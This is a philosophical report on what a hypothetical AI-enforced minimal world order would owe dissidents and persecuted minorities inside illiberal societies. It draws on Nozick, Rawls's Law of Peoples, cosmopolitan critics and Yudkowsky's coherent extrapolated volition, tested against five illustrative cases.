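# Dissidents and minorities inside illiberal societies under a minimal AI-enforced world order

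## The order, the enforcer and five people it might fail

A minimal AI-enforced world order is a hypothetical arrangement in which many societies govern themselves under a short list of shared rules, and one artificial intelligence is strong enough to make any of them comply. It appears in writing about the long-term future of AI as a way for people with deeply opposed ideas of the good life to live in peace once machines far surpass human abilities. But societies can be at peace with one another while the people inside them are not safe. A government that never threatens a neighbour may still jail its critics or take converts' children away. What, if anything, do the enforcer and the other societies owe those people?

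In this report, a thin order is a world order that enforces a few rules everywhere, such as a ban on aggression and a short list of human rights, and leaves the rest to each society. Each society therefore decides most of what people fight about in politics, including who may hold office, what newspapers may print, which faith the courts favour, who gets the children in a divorce and what schools teach. The enforcer is the AI system that upholds the rules, together with anyone who directs it. No society can resist it. A tolerated society is one that the enforcer leaves alone because it keeps the rules, whether it is a liberal democracy or a theocracy.

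If the list banned only aggression, a government could massacre its own citizens without breaking a rule. But no illiberal society could comply with a list that included every right in a liberal constitution, and an order that enforced one would no longer be thin. The list has to stop somewhere in between, and someone has to justify where.

### Where the picture comes from

The order's main precursor is the last chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state limited to protecting life, liberty, property and contract. In Nozick's thought experiment, anyone can imagine a world and the people in it, but each of those people can leave for a world they imagine themselves. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine a lasting world they would prefer. Nozick argues that in a stable world each person gets as much as their presence is worth to the others,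 since they would leave a world that offered less for one that offered more. Oppression could hardly last in a stable world, because its victims would leave.

Nozick notices that someone could imagine a world whose inhabitants want above all to live in it, "even though in it they are abject slaves." He rules this out by stipulating that nobody may describe a world in a way that they know guarantees its inhabitants will want to stay, whether by definition or through conditioning. Real societies are not bound by this rule, and because they bring up their own children, they can condition them to want to stay.

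The model's real-world counterpart is what Nozick calls the framework, a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and reshape. His argument for it doesn't depend on the model. He argues that people differ too much for one kind of community to suit everyone, and that even if a single best kind existed, nobody could design it in advance. He therefore thinks it is better to let many communities try different designs and see which ones people stay in.

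Communities inside Nozick's libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. They may limit which books circulate, regulate sexual behaviour or share all income equally, because people may agree to restrictions that no government could rightly impose on them. Nozick does not spell out which rights the framework upholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the natural reading, which is that the framework enforces the same rights as the minimal state, except those that people voluntarily gave up when they joined a community.

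The whole justification for leaving illiberal communities alone depends on that exception. Each of them, in Nozick's words, must "win and hold the voluntary adherence of its members." A thin order keeps the structure of his framework but drops this condition, since most people in a theocracy grew up there and never chose to join. Nozick sees part of the problem. He grants that it is more reasonable to tell people not to join a community they dislike than to tell them to leave one where they have put down roots, and he recalls that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America excused the practices of Czarist Russia. His remedy is a contract in which people entering a community can demand a promise of compensation if it later changes its character, but people born there had no chance to negotiate one.

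Nozick also acknowledges that reality falls well short of the model. Communities come into conflict, and it costs money to move or to find out what other places are like. Some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives or try to stop them from leaving. He therefore gives a central authority, if there is one, three main jobs: preventing communities from invading one another, settling disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforcing the individual's right to leave. He doesn't address how to control an authority powerful enough to do all this, because he says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. That omission looks much more serious if the authority is an AI than it did in 1974.

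Forty years later, the blogger Scott Alexander added to the picture an enforcer that nobody could defy. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, social-justice activists and free-market purists each start a community with its own charter, which may install an absolute monarch. The wizard could strike down warmongers himself but prefers to set up a united government with an army. That government forbids war between communities, stops any community whose pollution endangers the others, and bars anyone from broadcasting material into a community that has decided to keep it out.

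None of those three rules forbids a community from hurting its own members. Alexander relies on further rules, about leaving and about raising children, to protect them. The ban on unwanted broadcasts may even make a dissident's position worse, because "the community" decides how much contact with the outside it wants, and in an absolute monarchy the monarch makes that decision.

Interest in the idea has grown along with the prospect of very powerful AI. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, reviews what writers on AI alignment, effective altruism, rationalism and progress have proposed for the world after advanced AI, and concludes that Nozick's vision has "arguably" come closest to a consensus among them. These writers are a small group, and the consensus is perhaps weak even among them. MacAskill (2026), a founder of effective altruism, complains in *What sort of post-superintelligence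 society should we aim for?* that almost no one has described a positive vision of what should follow superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every domain. Both claims can be true if the few people who have described a good future have mostly described the same one.

Ramsahoye's ideal lies between two failures, a world where one culture has spread until no other is left and a world where every society has sealed itself off and nobody can get out. Defences against the first tend to produce the second. Aaron Aggarwal writes in a subsection of the article that a community that closes its borders to protect its culture also traps its members and suppresses dissent. Ramsahoye therefore makes non-interference conditional on a society meeting minimum liberal standards, above all freedom to leave and to enter. A regime that uses non-interference as cover for locking its people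 in may face "non-violent, strategically targeted interventions" intended to dismantle it. Ramsahoye leaves open what should happen if those interventions fail.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib offer a rival view. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best institutions for the far future, through transformative AI and the settlement of space. They examine whether the conditions behind the standard arguments for each institution will still hold. Several of these arguments bear directly on people at odds with their rulers. Rights keep a minority's interests from being swamped, and elections remove bad rulers without bloodshed, which would matter even more if dictators could live for centuries. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future with planets that mostly run their own affairs, under layers of federation that demand less the more worlds they cover.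 The widest layer looks much like a thin order. But the civilisation under it is broadly liberal, so the question of what to do about a theocracy that keeps the peace hardly comes up.

### The enforcer as a hypothesis

Whether anyone will build an enforcer is a separate question from what it would owe people if it existed. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) assumes that superintelligence arrives and works out what would follow for policy, without trying to show that it will arrive. We should treat the enforcer the same way.

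One reason to want an enforcer is the danger of new weapons. Bostrom and colleagues point out that advanced AI could lead to weapons that are cheap to build and able to destroy humanity, and that containing them might require unprecedented surveillance and cooperation. One response they mention is to favour paths of development that give some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination were about to fail. That actor would have roughly the power of an enforcer, though it might not limit itself to a short list of rules.

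There are also reasons to doubt that such an enforcer will appear. Goldstein and Salib note that no institution in history has held uncontested military and economic dominance over the world. They see no obvious path to one if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies, whose elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. They also give a numerical example against gambling on a benevolent takeover. In it, a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and steering society towards a future worth 50% of the best possible, while the liberal path is certain to reach 45%. If a failed takeover yields nothing, the attempt has an expected value of 10% of the best possible (0.2 × 50%), less than a quarter of what the liberal path delivers. The figures are invented, and a different guess about the odds would change the answer. Still, the example shows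 why someone could admire the thin order without wanting anybody to try to impose it by force.

The hypothesis is still useful because it removes the usual excuses for inaction. A government that does nothing about a massacre abroad can say it found out too late, lacked the troops, or feared a wider war. An AI that no society can resist would have few of these excuses. Any remaining reason for it to leave a society alone would have to be a moral one or a reason to distrust the AI.

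### Five cases

A thin order might fail people in different positions. A dissident is a person punished or threatened for rejecting their society's beliefs, rulers or customs. An internal minority is a group that is weaker than the society or community that contains it and may be mistreated by it. Weakness matters more than numbers here, so women can be an internal minority even where they make up half the community. A persecuted people is a whole group that others attack for what it is, whatever its members say or do.

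Dissidents and persecuted minorities need different kinds of help. A dissident can sometimes stay safe by keeping quiet, but that doesn't protect members of a persecuted minority, who weren't attacked for anything they said. Flying a dissident abroad may frustrate the government that wanted to silence them, whereas moving a village under attack to safety can give its attackers what they wanted. The two groups also overlap, and a minority with a real grievance against the state may treat its own dissidents harshly.

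Five cases cover most of this ground.

1. A woman belongs to a minority faith in a society with an official religion. She worships freely and runs a shop, nobody has ever threatened her, and officials consult the elders of her community about new laws. But the law reserves the posts of judge, minister and general for followers of the official religion. She would like to be a judge.

2. A journalist published accurate reports of bribery in a ministry. An ordinary court convicted him under a published law against insulting the state, and he is serving six years. His guards feed him properly and do not beat him.

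3. A woman has left the majority faith. The law allowed her to do so, and it allows her to leave the country too. But a family court has given her children to her husband, who stayed in the faith, and her share of the house and savings to his relatives. She may go whenever she likes, alone and with nothing.

4. A boy of twelve learns from an AI tutor that the elders of his community chose. It teaches mathematics and languages very well. It also hides the outside world: it leaves other societies out of the lessons and turns his questions about them aside. He is cheerful and has never complained.

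5. A village of three hundred people belongs to a minority that the surrounding society despises. Armed men have told them to be gone by the end of the week or die, and have already shot two of them. The police have not come. Some of the gunmen are soldiers out of uniform, and none of them has crossed a border.

The boy fits none of the definitions well, because he has rejected nothing and nobody is attacking him. He is a real-world example of the loophole in Nozick's thought experiment, a person who is content partly because those who want him to stay have made him so. Nozick says that children must somehow learn what alternatives the world holds. He also concedes that a community may think it important for its young not to hear of a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and he does not resolve the conflict.

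### Three questions

Each case raises three questions. Is what is happening unjust? If so, may the enforcer, other societies or private groups stop it, or only the society's own members? And what means may they use, on a scale from public protest through asylum to armed force?

An answer to the first question does not settle the other two. Someone can think the journalist's sentence is plainly unjust and still deny that any outsider may break open the prison. Someone else may hold that the enforcer can offer him a home if he gets out, but may not go in to fetch him. Nozick makes a similar separation. He does not expect people with illegitimate privileges to stand by peacefully while others claim their rights, but he declines to discuss "what legitimately may be done and what tactics would be best" when they resist.

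Whether a society treats someone unjustly and whether outsiders may intervene are separate questions, but people on both sides easily confuse them. Opponents of intervention feel some pressure to argue that the believer's exclusion, or even the journalist's sentence, is not so bad by local standards. People appalled by the same facts tend to treat their horror as a licence to act. Neither inference is sound, and John Rawls's scheme for relations among peoples depends on rejecting both, since it asks liberal societies to tolerate some societies that Rawls himself considers unjust.

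## Decency: what Rawls requires of a tolerated society

John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, spent most of his career working out what justice requires inside a liberal democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that liberal democracies should accept some nonliberal societies as equals. He calls these societies decent, which is a lower standard than just. Rawls admits that a decent society treats some of its members unjustly, but he thinks it meets enough conditions that outsiders should not try to make it liberal.

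Rawls asks more of outsiders than a thin order would. They must leave a decent society alone and also recognise it as an equal member, in good standing, of what he calls the Society of Peoples. Some societies qualify only to be left alone. A "benevolent absolutism", for example, respects human rights and threatens nobody, so Rawls holds that nobody may invade it, but he doesn't count it as a full member because it gives its subjects no real say in politics.

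### What a decent society must do

A decent society has no aggressive aims. It pursues its interests through diplomacy and trade. If it tries to spread its religion, it does so in ways that leave other societies independent.

Its law must also secure human rights for everyone. Rawls lists four:

- the right to life, including the means of subsistence and security
- the right to liberty, which covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought
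- the right to personal property
- formal equality, which means that the law treats similar cases similarly

Rawls leaves out several rights that a liberal constitution would include, such as free expression, the vote and equal liberty of conscience. Everyone may worship, but the state may favour one religion and close some posts to followers of the others. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, adds that Rawls also omits a general ban on discrimination.

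Rawls says the four rights are "among" the human rights, so the list is not complete, and he extends it in a footnote. He counts Articles 3 to 18 of the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as "human rights proper", subject to some questions of interpretation, and adds the conventions against genocide and apartheid. This leaves out free expression, which is in Article 19, and the vote, which is in Article 21.

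The footnote is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Article 7 guarantees everyone equal protection of the law without discrimination, Article 16 gives husband and wife equal rights when a marriage ends, and Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion. Read literally, these articles seem to forbid some of what Rawls allows elsewhere, such as closing high office to religious minorities. What he requires of a decent society therefore depends heavily on the questions of interpretation, which he never takes up.

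Rawls says that the rights on this list are necessary for any system of social cooperation. Where a government regularly violates them, people obey only because someone forces them to, as slaves do. Katzer points out that this explains why the list should contain at least these rights, but not why it shouldn't contain more. The reason for keeping the list short has to come from Rawls's case for toleration.

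The remaining conditions concern the law. It must impose real moral duties on everyone in the territory, so that people can see it as part of a shared idea of the common good, not merely as orders backed by force. Judges and other officials must also believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law serves that common good, and they show this by defending the law publicly, above all in court. Cynical regimes fail this test, but a regime of sincere fanatics might pass it, which is one reason the list of rights matters.

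### Consultation without elections

Rawls does not require a decent society to give its members a vote. In the one kind of decent society he describes in full, the government consults people through the groups they belong to, an arrangement he calls a decent consultation hierarchy.

1. Every person belongs to a group, such as a religious community or a corporation, and a body speaks for each group.
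2. Each body includes at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its basic interests.
3. At some point, often when a group chooses its representatives, its members can express political dissent.
4. The rulers weigh the views of every body before they decide. The decision is theirs, and they make it in the light of the society's "special priorities".
5. If anyone calls on them to do so, judges and other officials explain and justify the decision. They may not dismiss critics as incompetent.
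6. Critics need not accept the answer. They can protest again if they say why it fails to satisfy them, and officials then owe them a fuller reply.

Rawls borrows a defence of this arrangement from Hegel, who thought that isolated voters would look after their private economic interests, while people who speak for a group would think about the wider community.

Under this arrangement, officials must reply to their critics but never have to give way, and dissent must stay within "the basic framework of the common good idea of justice". Rawls also knows that rulers can misuse consultation. He notes that in Islamic political institutions it often served to get the caliph a commitment of loyalty, or sometimes to show him how strong the opposition was. A cynical ruler could go through all six steps for the same purposes, so the procedure is worth little without the good faith that Rawls demands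 of officials.

Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where Islam is the favoured religion and only Muslims can hold the highest political and judicial offices. Followers of other religions practise them without fear and keep most other civic rights. They can rise to senior command in the armed forces, which the government allows partly to strengthen their loyalty. Kazanistan's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual duty, and its rulers have never sought an empire. Representatives of the various groups meet in assemblies, where they raise objections that the government has to answer.

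Dissent in Kazanistan has also led to important reforms in the rights of women, because judges came to agree that the existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of the common good. Rawls expects consultation to produce change this way, with critics showing that a practice fails the society's own standards, so critics who reject those standards have far fewer effective arguments.

Rawls thinks that something like Kazanistan could exist, and he points to the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent. He calls such a society about the best we can realistically hope for, a view that *From Utopia to Kazanistan* (Tasioulas 2002) rejects as a counsel of despair. Real examples are harder to find. *International Toleration* (Tan 2005) says that no actual country qualifies but names Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia and Kuwait among those that come close. *Decent Peace,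 Stability and Justice* (Foerster) identifies Oman, Qatar and Singapore as actual decent societies.

Rawls's category of decent societies may be empty. Some writers hold that only democracies reliably protect even the basic rights on his list. Rawls doesn't dispute this, and he concedes that if history showed hierarchical regimes to be nearly always oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". An enforcer would weaken this objection, since it could uphold those rights where a society's own institutions failed to. It would have more difficulty making officials listen to their critics in good faith.

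### The case for tolerating an injustice

Rawls accepts that he needs strong reasons for leaving a known injustice alone. He begins by questioning an inference. Many liberals reason that non-liberal societies deny people equal freedom, and that other societies may therefore put pressure on them. Rawls replies that the "therefore" needs an argument of its own. His argument for the opposite conclusion goes roughly like this:

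1. Peoples have self-respect, much as persons do. If liberal societies punish a decent people for not being liberal, they wound that self-respect and cause lasting bitterness.
2. It is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, so a people's power to govern itself is worth protecting.
3. Decent societies can reform themselves, and they are more likely to do so if outsiders treat them with respect.
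4. Only strong reasons could justify denying a people respect, and the obvious ones don't apply to a society that protects human rights, consults its members and answers dissent.
5. Liberal societies should therefore tolerate decent ones, despite the injustice inside them.

The first premise assumes that a people is a single group with a shared pride. Buchanan (2000) objects that Rawls "gives short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities". He argues that the populations of states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that Rawls offers no principles for conflicts between groups within a state. Where a dominant group rules a resentful minority, sanctions against the government might humiliate the dominant group but encourage the minority.

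Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, quotes that complaint and tries to answer it. He argues that a society earns respect through genuine collective self-government. Its institutions must give a voice to dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged, and its rulers must respond to them. This is a good answer to Buchanan, but it succeeds only by setting a stricter standard. A state that a large minority regards as an occupying power would no longer qualify, and the already short list of plausible decent societies would get shorter.

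Tan objects that tolerating decent societies fails the dissenters inside them. He imagines women who may question their inferior political position only through male heads of household or religious leaders, so the hierarchy they object to controls how they can object. The example is a little unfair to Rawls, who says that any group representing women's fundamental interests must include a majority of women. But Tan's objection still holds, because even a body made up entirely of women could dissent only within the society's idea of the common good, and that idea may be what assigns women a lower place.

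Critics also charge that decent societies must be oppressive by Rawls's own account, because he argued in earlier work that no free society can unite around one religion unless the state uses oppressive power. Maffettone (2015), in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, replies that we can't call a use of power oppressive without some standard of how a state should use it. If critics take that standard from liberalism, they have already assumed that every society ought to be liberal. This reply clears Rawls of contradicting himself, but it is weaker against Tan, because a woman inside the society who demands equality is not an outsider applying a foreign standard.

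The argument depends most on the second premise, about self-determination. Katzer thinks this premise best explains why Rawls's list is so short, but he also finds a gap in it. Self-determination usually means freedom from coercion, and a society that faces criticism or loses some aid because of its laws can still keep those laws. The premise therefore supports a ban on forcing decent societies to change. Rawls also wants to rule out milder pressure, which requires a much more controversial claim about what self-determination protects.

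Defenders of Rawls argue that even liberal societies would have reason to prefer a short list. Samuel Freeman, whose argument Maffettone takes up, says that liberal peoples already protect liberal rights at home and so gain nothing by writing them into international law. Maffettone adds that they would lose something, because other countries would acquire a say in how each of them interprets its own freedoms. A democracy facing repeated terrorist attacks, for example, might want tighter limits on speech that supports the terrorists, and he thinks its own citizens should make that decision. (Tan answers that the agreement should be among persons and not peoples, which is a separate dispute.)

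Katzer is not persuaded that a longer list of rights would take control of policy away from states, because international bodies rarely compel a state to honour rights such as free speech. That may be true of international law as it stands, but under an enforcer no society could choose to interpret a listed right differently. An enforcer therefore strengthens the case for a short list of enforceable rights, but it does not show that outsiders should judge a society by the same short list.

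Rawls's third premise is a prediction, and he gives little evidence for it. His example of reform from within, Kazanistan, is imaginary. Tan agrees with part of the prediction, since he thinks foreign military action can rally people behind the most conservative forces in a society. He doubts that trade incentives or open criticism would do the same. Neither philosopher tests his view against a set of real cases. Even if Rawls is right about the long run, a prisoner serving a six-year sentence may get nothing from a reform that takes a generation.

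These premises rest on an analogy that Rawls (1993) had already drawn in an essay also called *The Law of Peoples*. Just as a liberal state respects citizens whose religions are not liberal, liberal societies should respect other societies organised around such religions. Tan replies that a liberal state tolerates illiberal beliefs but not illiberal government. A member of a strict sect in a liberal country keeps all her rights as a citizen, while a member of a decent society has no second set of rights to fall back on. Maffettone cites Thomas Porter's answer that in both cases liberals owe a justification to anyone willing to follow fair rules for the right reasons. But Maffettone grants that this commitment can conflict with the commitment to liberal justice, and he doesn't claim to settle how to weigh the two.

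### Paying a society to liberalise

Rawls takes toleration so far that he objects even to rewarding decent societies for becoming more liberal. He thinks an organisation like the United Nations should not offer its members such rewards, because this would set liberal and decent members against each other. Liberal governments should not offer subsidies for this purpose either, though their private citizens may raise money for it. A decent society may ask for a loan to fund its own reforms, but the lender should treat it like any other loan.

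Tan would allow much more. He approves of trade incentives, cultural exchange and making membership of special trading blocs depend on liberal reform, and he cites the European Union's conditions for joining. But he would not use force just because a regime is illegitimate, since force must meet further tests such as last resort and proportionality. He says his position and Rawls's may differ little in practice on armed intervention.

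Rawls lets liberal peoples criticize decent societies, but not back their objections with sanctions or money. He says that critical objections will continue, and that raising them "is the right of liberal peoples". Commentators sometimes make him stricter than he is. Macedo writes that Rawls wants liberal peoples to refrain even from official criticism of decent societies, and Tan finds room in Rawls's view only for criticism by private citizens.

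Rawls's worry about financial incentives makes more sense for an enforcer than for an ordinary government. He wants the foreign policy of liberal peoples not to "take on the appearance of being coercive". If Norway offers a grant for legal reform, the other government can refuse and expect to lose only the grant. That government would find this harder to believe if the offer came from a system that could depose it at will. An order might reasonably keep its enforcer from trying to persuade governments, and leave incentives to societies and private groups that lack such power.

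### Where toleration ends

Rawls calls a regime an outlaw state if it wages war for its own advantage or violates human rights. Other societies need not tolerate it. They can expose its abuses in a public forum, refuse it economic help and shut it out of cooperative arrangements. In grave cases they may use force.

In the main text, Rawls justifies this partly on the grounds that outlaw states are "aggressive and dangerous", so everyone is safer if they change. That leaves open what to do about a government that persecutes only its own people. Tan reports Freeman's view that such a government is still a serious potential threat to world peace. An enforcer would remove this reason for acting, because it would stop any war a state started. Any case for protecting the victims would then have to rest on what is happening to them.

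Rawls gives such a case in the notes. He holds that a state that violates the rights of some of its minorities is an outlaw even if it does not threaten its neighbours. He imagines a developed society, rather like the Aztecs, that is harmless to others but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. He says outsiders should first try to persuade it that it cannot take part in international cooperation while it does this. If the offences are egregious and sanctions fail, armed intervention "would be acceptable and would be called for".

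Rawls never defines "egregious". His examples, slavery and human sacrifice, are both grave abuses, a category that here covers killing, torture, enslavement, mass expulsion and comparable wrongs, but not unequal or restricted liberty. Katzer points out that respecting the listed rights protects a society from forcible intervention, but violating them does not automatically make it a target. Katzer doubts, for instance, that Rawls would send in troops to secure the freedom to practise a particular religion.

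### The five cases under Rawls's rules

Of the five cases, only the threatened village clearly qualifies for outside help. The gunmen endanger the villagers' lives and security, and Rawls lists the protection of ethnic groups from mass murder among the urgent rights. Some of the gunmen are soldiers and the police have stayed away, so the government can't easily pass the attack off as private crime. But Rawls would allow force only after sanctions have failed, and the villagers have until the end of the week. That sequence suits a long-standing institution like temple slavery, but the enforcer would need permission to skip the earlier steps to prevent a massacre that is days away.

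The woman who left her faith has a strong but uncertain claim. Rawls requires that no religion be persecuted, and he lists personal property among the human rights. He also says that a decent society must allow emigration and help those who leave, though he doesn't say what they may take with them. A court that strips a woman of her children and savings because of her beliefs seems to punish conscience. A defender of the court could reply that the law treats every convert alike, which is all that formal equality demands. The footnote on the Universal Declaration would help her, since Articles 16 to 18 cover divorce, property and changing one's religion, but only if we read those articles at face value. Consultation is also a problem for her because it works through groups, and she has left one and may not yet belong to another that will speak for her.

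The government probably failed to be decent when it jailed the journalist, because officials should have responded to his reports instead. He did not even attack the society's idea of the common good, which presumably does not include bribery. Yet free expression is not on Rawls's list of human rights, an ordinary court tried him under a published law, and nobody has tortured him. Unless six years in prison for accurate reporting violates his liberty of thought, his society has kept the listed rights. If so, it may lose its good standing, but Rawls's rules still protect it from both sanctions and force.

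The woman who wants to be a judge lives in a society much like Kazanistan. Her representatives can object to the law that excludes her, receive a reply and object again. Rawls agrees that liberal justice condemns her exclusion, but he holds that even if the rulers keep refusing to end it, no liberal government should even pay them to do so.

The boy is the hardest to fit into Rawls's account, because Rawls relies on dissent to bring injustice to light and the boy has none to express. The right to freedom of thought might cover him, but Rawls doesn't say whether it includes learning that other ways of life exist. Tan would at least be suspicious, since he thinks that a society with no visible dissent may have indoctrinated its members, and that outsiders should try to find out whether it has. But under Rawls's procedure, an investigator would have to hear from the boy through his group, and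 the elders who chose his tutor may well speak for that group.

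## Parties to the agreement: societies or persons

In Rawls's decent society, people speak to their rulers through groups. Similarly, to find fair rules between societies, Rawls imagines an agreement between whole peoples. If the parties were individual people, they would probably demand much more protection for dissidents and minorities, because any of them might turn out to be a dissident or belong to a minority.

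### The original position

Rawls first used his thought experiment, the original position, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to find fair rules for a single society. Each citizen has a representative who seeks the best terms for them. But a "veil of ignorance" keeps the representatives from knowing whom they act for, including the citizen's creed, tastes, talents and place in society. A representative whose client might be a Catholic or an atheist can't safely agree to an official church. Rawls argues that the representatives would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, fair equality of opportunity, and only those economic inequalities that benefit the worst off.

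In Rawls's 1993 essay *The Law of Peoples*, each party to the agreement between societies represents a people. The veil of ignorance hides the size of that people's territory and population, its strength and its natural resources, so the representative of a large country can't tailor the rules to large countries. Rawls thinks the parties would adopt familiar principles of international law, under which peoples are independent and equal, keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and honour human rights.

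Liberal peoples reach this agreement among themselves, and decent peoples then reach the same one separately. Samuel Freeman, in a chapter also titled *The Law of Peoples*, suggests that the agreements are separate because a joint one might look like a deal in which liberal peoples gave up on spreading liberty and decent peoples gave up on sharing the liberals' wealth.

This arrangement makes the veil of ignorance thinner. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, points out that the parties know whether they represent a liberal or a decent people. So a party acting for a society with an official religion need not guard against the risk of being an unbeliever there.

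### How a persecuted person drops out

In the domestic version of Rawls's original position, the woman who would like to be a judge has a representative who acts for her alone. In the international version, one representative acts for her entire society, including the officials who exclude her, and interprets that society's interests according to its own idea of justice. If that idea reserves judgeships for followers of the official religion, the representative has no reason to object. Rawls sees no inconsistency in this, because he thinks a people can reasonably insist on equality with other peoples even if its own members are unequal.

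The journalist is no better off, because his society's representative wants independence and stable institutions, and a worldwide rule on press freedom would only give outsiders a reason to interfere.

Rawls's account also leaves out dissidents because it describes an ideal case. Freeman explains that everyone in a well-ordered decent society accepts its idea of the common good, though they may disagree about how to apply it, so the model includes no one who rejects the idea itself. Freeman doubts, though only in an aside, that Rawls would call liberal dissidents in such a society unreasonable.

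The villagers have no representative, because a government that takes part in driving them out is an outlaw state, and Rawls gives outlaw states no place in the agreement. This keeps the persecutors from shaping the rules, but it also excludes their victims. The villagers still benefit from the principle that peoples must honour human rights, but only because the representatives of other peoples chose it.

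Pogge concludes that the interests of individuals "do not count at all" when Rawls's parties choose the rules. He adds that Rawls never settles which groups are peoples, and asks about the Kurds, the Chechens and the Sami, whose homelands cross state borders or lie inside larger states. If such a group doesn't count as a people, its representative may be the government it is in conflict with.

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge are the best-known defenders of a global original position. They are cosmopolitans, who think that justice is ultimately owed to individuals wherever they live. In the global version, every person in the world has a representative, and no representative knows which society their client lives in. Beitz and Pogge wanted mainly to show that rich countries owe more to poor ones, but the same reasoning applies to persecution. A representative whose client might be one of the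 villagers would insist on a ban on massacre and expulsion. One whose client might be the journalist or the boy would also want free expression and an honest education. The client might equally be a contented member of a strict religious community, so the parties would have some reason to leave room for such communities, but much less reason to let them govern people who reject them.

Rawls considered this alternative, and writes in *The Law of Peoples* that it might well lead to the same rules. That seems unlikely, since parties who know they might be the journalist have an obvious reason to ask for more. He objects that the alternative treats everyone in the world as free and equal, which is a liberal idea, and so "makes the basis of the law of peoples too narrow". He worries that people who aren't liberals could not accept the reasoning behind the rules, even if they could live with the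 rules themselves. This objection doesn't depend on the rules being the same.

Pogge thinks this worry would justify a smaller change than the one Rawls makes. Liberal and decent societies both claim to care about the good of their members, so the parties could represent peoples and still give weight to any individual interest that both kinds of society recognise. Pogge has economic interests in mind. His suggestion would help the villagers, since both kinds of society recognise an interest in staying alive, but it would do little for the woman who wants to be a judge.

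### Why Rawls chose peoples

The philosopher Leif Wenar offers a sympathetic explanation of Rawls's choice. Wenar (2004), in *The unity of Rawls's work*, argues that Rawls is asking when it is legitimate to force rules on people. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Rules backed by force must be acceptable to the people they bind, or at least to those who are willing to cooperate on reasonable or decent terms.
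2. People across the world disagree about religion and the good life even more than the citizens of one democracy do, so no single doctrine can supply the rules.
3. The rules must therefore come from ideas that are already part of the world's shared political life, such as the traditions of international law.
4. Those traditions contain many ideas about how peoples should treat one another, but few about how individuals in different societies should.
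5. The parties to the agreement should therefore be peoples.

In *Why Rawls is not a Cosmopolitan Egalitarian*, Wenar (2006) says that Rawls's theory "shows no direct concern for individuals", though he thinks it may be more plausible than its critics suppose. In *Contractualism and global economic justice*, Wenar (2001) finds that the theory can't produce rules for the whole world economy, and proposes a cosmopolitan original position to fill the gap.

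The fourth step is open to doubt, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a central document in world politics, is about what individuals are owed. Wenar could reply that it mostly covers how governments should treat people under their own rule, not what strangers in different countries owe one another. That reply works better for wealth than for persecution, because the journalist is asking for something his own government already owes him under the Declaration.

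The first step also causes trouble because, although peoples choose the rules, the rules must be acceptable to individual persons, including dissidents. If Freeman is right that a dissident can reject her society's official values without being unreasonable, someone has to explain why she should accept a world order that leaves her to the people who enforce those values.

Freeman himself defends Rawls on different grounds. He argues that cooperation within a society is special because people need it to develop as moral and rational beings, and because they have no choice but to live under its rules. Those rules must therefore be justifiable to each of them. Dealings between societies are normally voluntary and go no further than their treaties. An enforcer would weaken this contrast between compulsory and voluntary cooperation, because nobody could opt out of a thin order. By Freeman's own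 reasoning, its rules would then also need to be justifiable to each person under them.

Rawls might reject the enforcer altogether. He agrees with Kant that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. An AI that no society can resist would probably prevent the civil wars, but it would increase the danger of despotism.

### Asking everyone: coherent extrapolated volition

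Cosmopolitans use the global original position only as a thought experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a machine should actually work out what everyone would want. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do what humanity would want on reflection, so far as people's considered wishes agree.

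*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what you know. An AI following CEV would do the same on a vast scale, working out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act where most of them would agree, for instance on not being killed by a rogue machine, and leave them alone where they wouldn't, for instance on pizza toppings. Yudkowsky thinks CEV is far too hard for a first attempt at a superintelligent AI.

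CEV counts every living person, including small children and isolated tribes that have never heard of AI. Arbital's reason is that the builders would be jerks if they ignored powerless people who will have to live in the resulting future. All five people in our cases would therefore have a say. The boy would gain most, because the AI would work out what he would want if he knew everything his tutor hides from him.

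But CEV has no veil of ignorance. In the global original position, a religious fanatic's representative doesn't know that the client is a fanatic and has to worry that the client might be one of the victims. Under CEV, the fanatic's wishes, including any wish to see other people suffer, go into the calculation along with everyone else's.

People will still disagree after reflection, so the AI needs a way to settle their disagreements. Yudkowsky borrowed one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that a person torn between several moral theories could imagine a parliament where delegates represent each theory. In CEV's version, each human being has a delegate. The delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the vote and give each of them an equal chance of becoming dictator. No lottery takes place, but every deal has to be better than holding one.

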